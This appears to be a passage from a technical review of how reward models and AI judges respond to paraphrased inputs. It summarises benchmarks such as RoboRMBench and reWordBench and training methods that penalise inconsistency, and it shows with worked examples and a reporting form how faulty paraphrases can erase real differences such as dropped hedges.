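*Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (Jeung, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) tested averaging on models that watch a recording of a robot and score its progress towards a stated goal from 1 to 5. Its benchmark, RoboRMBench, has 2,390 recordings and 21,673 rewordings of the goals. The robot's behaviour, which corresponds to the answer, stays the same when the task is reworded. Three models checked the rewordings, and in a sample of 210 they caught 24 of the 25 that people had flagged as changing the meaning.

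Some rewordings described the result of an action instead of the action itself, or the reverse. With these rewordings, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite gave the same recording both a failing score (1 or 2) and a passing score (4 or 5) in 60.7% of cases, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 16.4%. Averaging scores over five new variants of each wording reduced both these contradictions and the error compared with human scores, but didn't eliminate either. Part of the drop in contradictions is probably arithmetic, since a 1 and a 5 average to 3, which counts as neither a failure nor a pass.

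Faulty rewordings also shrink real differences. Suppose wording A of the stroke answer deserves an 8 for certainty and wording C, which drops the "may", deserves a 5. If one of four supposedly equivalent versions of A also omits the "may", a perfect judge's average for A is (8 + 8 + 8 + 5) / 4 = 7.25. The gap between A and C then falls from 3 points to 2.25.

The extra model calls and human work limit this remedy. In Soumik's comparison, a rubric needed one model call per verdict, judging a pair in both orders needed two, and a majority vote needed three. Averaging over rewordings of an answer also requires people to certify rewordings for every answer, so it suits small sets of important grades. Rewordings of the instructions take less work because people can certify them once and use them for every answer, but averaging over them mainly corrects sensitivity to the instructions.

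### Retrain the judge on paraphrases

Retraining takes a lot of compute at first but adds no calls afterwards. *reWordBench* measures how reward models respond to rewording and tries to train one that is less sensitive to it.

The benchmark starts from RewardBench, a collection of prompts that each have a better and a worse response. It applies 28 kinds of changes that should not affect which response is better. Some paraphrase the text or translate it into Spanish and back. Others add typos, put spaces around punctuation, or place ten quotation marks on each side of the text. In the original math items, the better response always gave its final answer in a box and the worse one always gave it under an "Answer" heading, so another change swaps these formats.

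The main test compares rankings instead of scores, because even a change that preserves meaning can make an answer slightly worse. A judge could reasonably take marks off for the quotation marks, for example. But if both responses have them, both should lose about the same amount and their order should stay the same. If y₁ is the better response to prompt x, y₂ is the worse one, and x′, y₁′ and y₂′ are the changed versions, the requirement is

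RM(x, y₁) > RM(x, y₂) exactly when RM(x′, y₁′) > RM(x′, y₂′)

where RM is the reward model's score. This works well for quotation marks. It is less secure for paraphrases, since a paraphrasing model may improve a clumsy response more than a polished one.

The researchers tested ten leading reward models, and all of them lost accuracy, meaning that they gave the better response the higher score less often. Changing the answer format cut one model's accuracy in mathematics from over 95% to 73%. That model had apparently learned to associate boxed answers with correct ones.

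To train a steadier model, they had Llama 3 70B paraphrase each response y in the training data, giving y′. If s is the recorded score for y, training minimised the average of

(RM(x, y) − s)² + α(RM(x, y) − RM(x, y′))²

The first term keeps scores close to the recorded ones. The second penalises the model for scoring a response and its paraphrase differently. The strength of this penalty is controlled by α, which is set to 10. The table shows results for three of the four groups of items. "Chat Hard" contains conversations in which the two responses differ subtly.

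| Items | Training | Accuracy on originals | Accuracy after changes | Points lost | Points lost to paraphrase alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Standard | 93.6% | 78.3% | 15.3 | 5.0 |
| Chat | With penalty | 90.5% | 82.6% | 7.9 | 1.4 |
| Chat Hard | Standard | 70.6% | 54.1% | 16.6 | 6.6 |
| Chat Hard | With penalty | 66.4% | 57.7% | 8.7 | 6.4 |
| Safety | Standard | 84.6% | 75.3% | 9.2 | 11.8 |
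| Safety | With penalty | 78.9% | 73.1% | 5.8 | 3.9 |

The penalty roughly halved the points lost on Chat and Chat Hard, even though most of the changes were unlike the paraphrases used in training. But the loss can shrink either because the model gets better at the changed items or because it gets worse at the originals. On Chat, 4.3 points of the reduction came from higher accuracy on the changed items and 3.1 from lower accuracy on the originals. On Chat Hard, more than half came from lower accuracy on the originals. On Safety, the new model was less accurate on both, and it looks steadier only because its accuracy on the originals fell further.

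The researchers consider accuracy on the changed items a better guide to quality, since a model can do well on the originals by learning accidental patterns. This is convincing for the boxed answers in mathematics, but less so for the subtle differences in Chat Hard, where training on paraphrases barely reduced the loss from paraphrasing, from 6.6 points to 6.4. Some of the paraphrases may have erased the detail that made one response better. The researchers checked only a small number by hand and acknowledge that they can't guarantee the paraphrases are equivalent to the originals.

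The steadier reward model helped in choosing among answers. When it and the standard model each picked the best of 64 responses, the steadier model's picks won up to 59% of the comparisons. Llama 3 70B both wrote the paraphrases and judged these comparisons, so human judges would have provided stronger evidence.

### Three other training methods

*Guarding the Meaning* trains guard models without human labels. The guard gives each of n paraphrases a probability pᵢ of being safe. A program derives one target p* from these probabilities, and training reduces the average of |pᵢ − p*|.

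Using the mean as the target often produced the fewest changed labels, but it did so largely by pushing scores towards "safe", and accuracy fell slightly. The researchers got better results by moving the target away from outliers. They used the 25th percentile if a few paraphrases looked much safer than the rest, and the 75th if a few looked much less safe.

The paper's paraphrases are a weakness. A small model filtered them, and in a separate, earlier test of that model, people had judged only 64% of the pairs it accepted to be very similar, though the share was higher at stricter settings. One of the paper's examples pairs "They are required to return to their respective national jurisdictions" with "They should go back to their own country". The second sentence is a familiar taunt aimed at immigrants, so there is some reason to score it differently. Llama Guard 3 gave the two sentences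 safety scores of 0.50 and 0.02 before training, and 0.19 and 0.06 after.

Jeung and colleagues added a penalty for variance to the training of a robot judge. If τ is a recording and g₁ to gₖ are rewordings of its goal, they minimised

prediction error + λ · Var[R(τ, g₁), …, R(τ, gₖ)]

where R is the judge's score and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Both contradictions and errors fell sharply, but they report no model trained on the same data without the penalty. RR-4B, a model of similar size that other researchers had trained on robot recordings, gave contradictory scores in 8.6% of cases and had an average error of 0.46 points. Most of the improvement may therefore come from ordinary training on the task.

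*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) presents Crome, which also teaches a reward model when its score should change. A language model edits an answer to make it better or worse in one respect, such as factual accuracy, and the reward model learns to prefer the better version. To teach the reward model what to ignore, Crome pairs two answers with an unrelated question and labels them a tie. Neither answers the question, so their differences in style and length shouldn't matter. The researchers also tried labeling paraphrases as ties, but they warn that rewriting an answer can accidentally change properties that should affect its score.

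| Method and model | Measure of steadiness | Before → after | Measure of accuracy | Before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Guarding the Meaning*, Llama Guard 3 8B | Answers for which a paraphrase changed the label | 44.5% → 24.7% | Correct safety labels | 72.5% → 74.5% |
| Jeung and colleagues, Qwen3-VL 4B | Recordings with both failing and passing scores | 20.0% → 5.7% | Average error in points | 1.02 → 0.37 |
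| Srivastava and colleagues, Gemma 2 9B | Accuracy after reWordBench changes | 60.0% → 67.9% | Accuracy on RewardBench | 80.6% → 85.2% |

The three measures of steadiness aren't comparable. The 44.5% for Llama Guard is an average over answers it first scored as clearly unsafe, doubtful and clearly safe. Only 0.25% of the clearly safe ones ever changed label. For Crome, "before" means standard training on the original preferences, and the figures come from a version that used the open model Gemma 3 27B to write the edits.

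With Crome, accuracy rose on both the original and the changed items, which makes its results the most encouraging for a developer worried about over-invariance. But RewardBench doesn't isolate small edits such as a dropped hedge, so the developer would still need to test for those.

### Why steadiness can cost sensitivity

*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) gives a general argument for why a steadier model can miss more real changes. The paper studies images, but the argument also applies to answers.

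Let d(x, y) be the distance between two texts, measured for example by the number of changed words. Suppose a developer trains a judge to keep its verdict for every text within distance ε of the original. Under a rubric for certainty, wording B is equivalent to A and wording C is not, but C is closer to A, so d(A, C) < d(A, B).

No value of ε prevents both errors, because any ε large enough to include B also includes C. If C is included, the judge learns to ignore the missing "may". If B is excluded, the judge may still change its verdict between A and B.

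A better measure of distance would help, but Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding one with no such conflicts is as hard as building a perfect judge. A judge with such a measure could grade any new answer by copying the grade of the nearest answer with a known grade.

They demonstrated the problem on handwritten digits. One model had a mathematical guarantee that, for 87% of test images, no change below a certain size would alter the label it assigned. The researchers made 50 edits by hand within that limit, many of which turned one digit into another. The model agreed with people about the edited digits only 12% of the time. The guarantee was valid, but it covered changes that should have altered the label.

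In *Balanced Adversarial Training*, Chen, Ji and Evans (2022) found the same trade-off in text. They trained BERT, an early language model, to decide whether one sentence follows from another. A program then searched for synonyms that would wrongly change BERT's answer, and for an antonym that would wrongly leave it unchanged.

| Training | Synonyms wrongly changed the answer | Antonym wrongly left it unchanged |
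|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 36.6% | 57.5% |
| With synonyms | 10.6% | 63.3% |
| With synonyms and antonyms | 25.7% | 34.3% |

Training with synonyms alone made BERT more consistent when words were replaced with synonyms, but less able to notice antonyms. Training with both synonyms and antonyms reduced both kinds of error compared with ordinary training. The trade-off was that it reduced synonym errors less than training with synonyms alone.

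*RelPRM* (Gui, Chen and Zhang, 2026) combines these ideas in a judge of reasoning about images. The researchers used a program that drew each scene and could check whether any claim about it was true. They trained the judge on edits that reverse a claim's truth, edits irrelevant to the claim, and paraphrases of it. Two paraphrases can get different scores, but if an edit to the image makes both false, their scores should change by similar amounts. The researchers point out that a judge could meet this requirement by giving every claim the same score, so they also trained it on correct labels and rewarded it for separating true claims from false ones.

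### What faulty paraphrases teach

Training on paraphrases is especially risky if some of them drop hedges. A simplified example shows how much damage the penalty from *reWordBench* could do.

Suppose hedged answers like A deserve an 8 for certainty and unhedged ones like C deserve a 5. The training data has equal numbers of each, with correct scores. A share q of the paraphrases of hedged answers drop the hedge, and all other paraphrases are faithful. If a is the score the judge learns for hedged answers and c the score for unhedged ones, training minimises

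(a − 8)² + (c − 5)² + αq(a − c)²

The first two terms pull the scores towards 8 and 5, while the third pulls them together. Setting the derivatives to zero gives

a − c = 3 / (1 + 2αq)

With α = 10, the gap that should be 3 points becomes:

| Paraphrases of hedged answers that drop the hedge | Gap between A and C |
|---|---|
| None | 3.0 points |
| 1% | 2.5 points |
| 10% | 1.0 point |
| 40% | 0.3 points |

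Models asked to preserve certainty still changed it in about 40% of paraphrased scientific findings, as described earlier, though not all of those changes removed a hedge. A real judge uses many more features than this one, so the exact figures will differ. But a fault rate of only 10% could still do serious harm, even though every score in the original data was correct.

Using a weaker penalty or adding the paraphrases as ordinary training examples with the original's score would do less damage, but neither would correct the faulty pairs. In this example, adding the paraphrases this way leaves a gap of 2.5 points at a 40% fault rate.

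A test built from the same kind of paraphrases would miss the harm. The retrained judge would give A and C nearly equal scores, the tester would count this as consistency, and the flip rate would fall. Only pairs that people have certified as different would show that the judge no longer responded to hedges.

### A reporting form

A short form can show whether a remedy has made a judge better or only more consistent. This example is for a hypothetical judge of medical answers, which its developer retrained on 20,000 unchecked, model-written paraphrases.

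| Entry | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Criterion | Whether the certainty expressed fits the evidence, from 1 to 10, ignoring style and order | Same |
| Certifiers | Two patients and a statistician, who saw no verdicts | Same |
| Contested share | 36 of 300 pairs (12%) | Same |
| Flips on contested pairs | 14 of 36 (39%) | 9 of 36 (25%) |
| Repeat baseline | 24 of 240 (10%) | 22 of 240 (9%) |
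| Flips on equivalent pairs | 72 of 240 (30%) | 36 of 240 (15%) |
| Real changes scored in the right direction | 70 of 100 (70%) | 52 of 100 (52%) |
| Dropped hedges among these | 30 of 40 (75%) | 12 of 40 (30%) |

The certifiers found 240 of the 300 pairs equivalent and 24 different. The tester then added 76 pairs with deliberate changes, which the certifiers also confirmed, bringing the number of pairs with real differences to 100. A flip here means any change in the score.

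After retraining, the judge's flip rate on equivalent pairs halved, and its excess over the repeat baseline fell from 20 percentage points to about 6. But the judge also became worse at detecting real changes. It missed 22 that it had previously scored correctly and detected only 4 that it had previously missed, a net loss of 18 points, with a 95% interval from about 9 to 27. If the developer published only the flips on equivalent pairs, readers would not see this loss and the retraining would look like a success.

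The whole decline came from dropped hedges (last row), since the judge scored 40 of the other 60 real changes correctly both before and after retraining. This suggests that many of the training paraphrases had dropped hedges too.

The developer should keep using the old version for now. Before retraining again, they should remove the paraphrases that changed how certain the answer was, and add pairs in which the answer that drops a hedge gets a lower score. They should then fill in the form again with new pairs, because the old ones influenced how they trained the judge.
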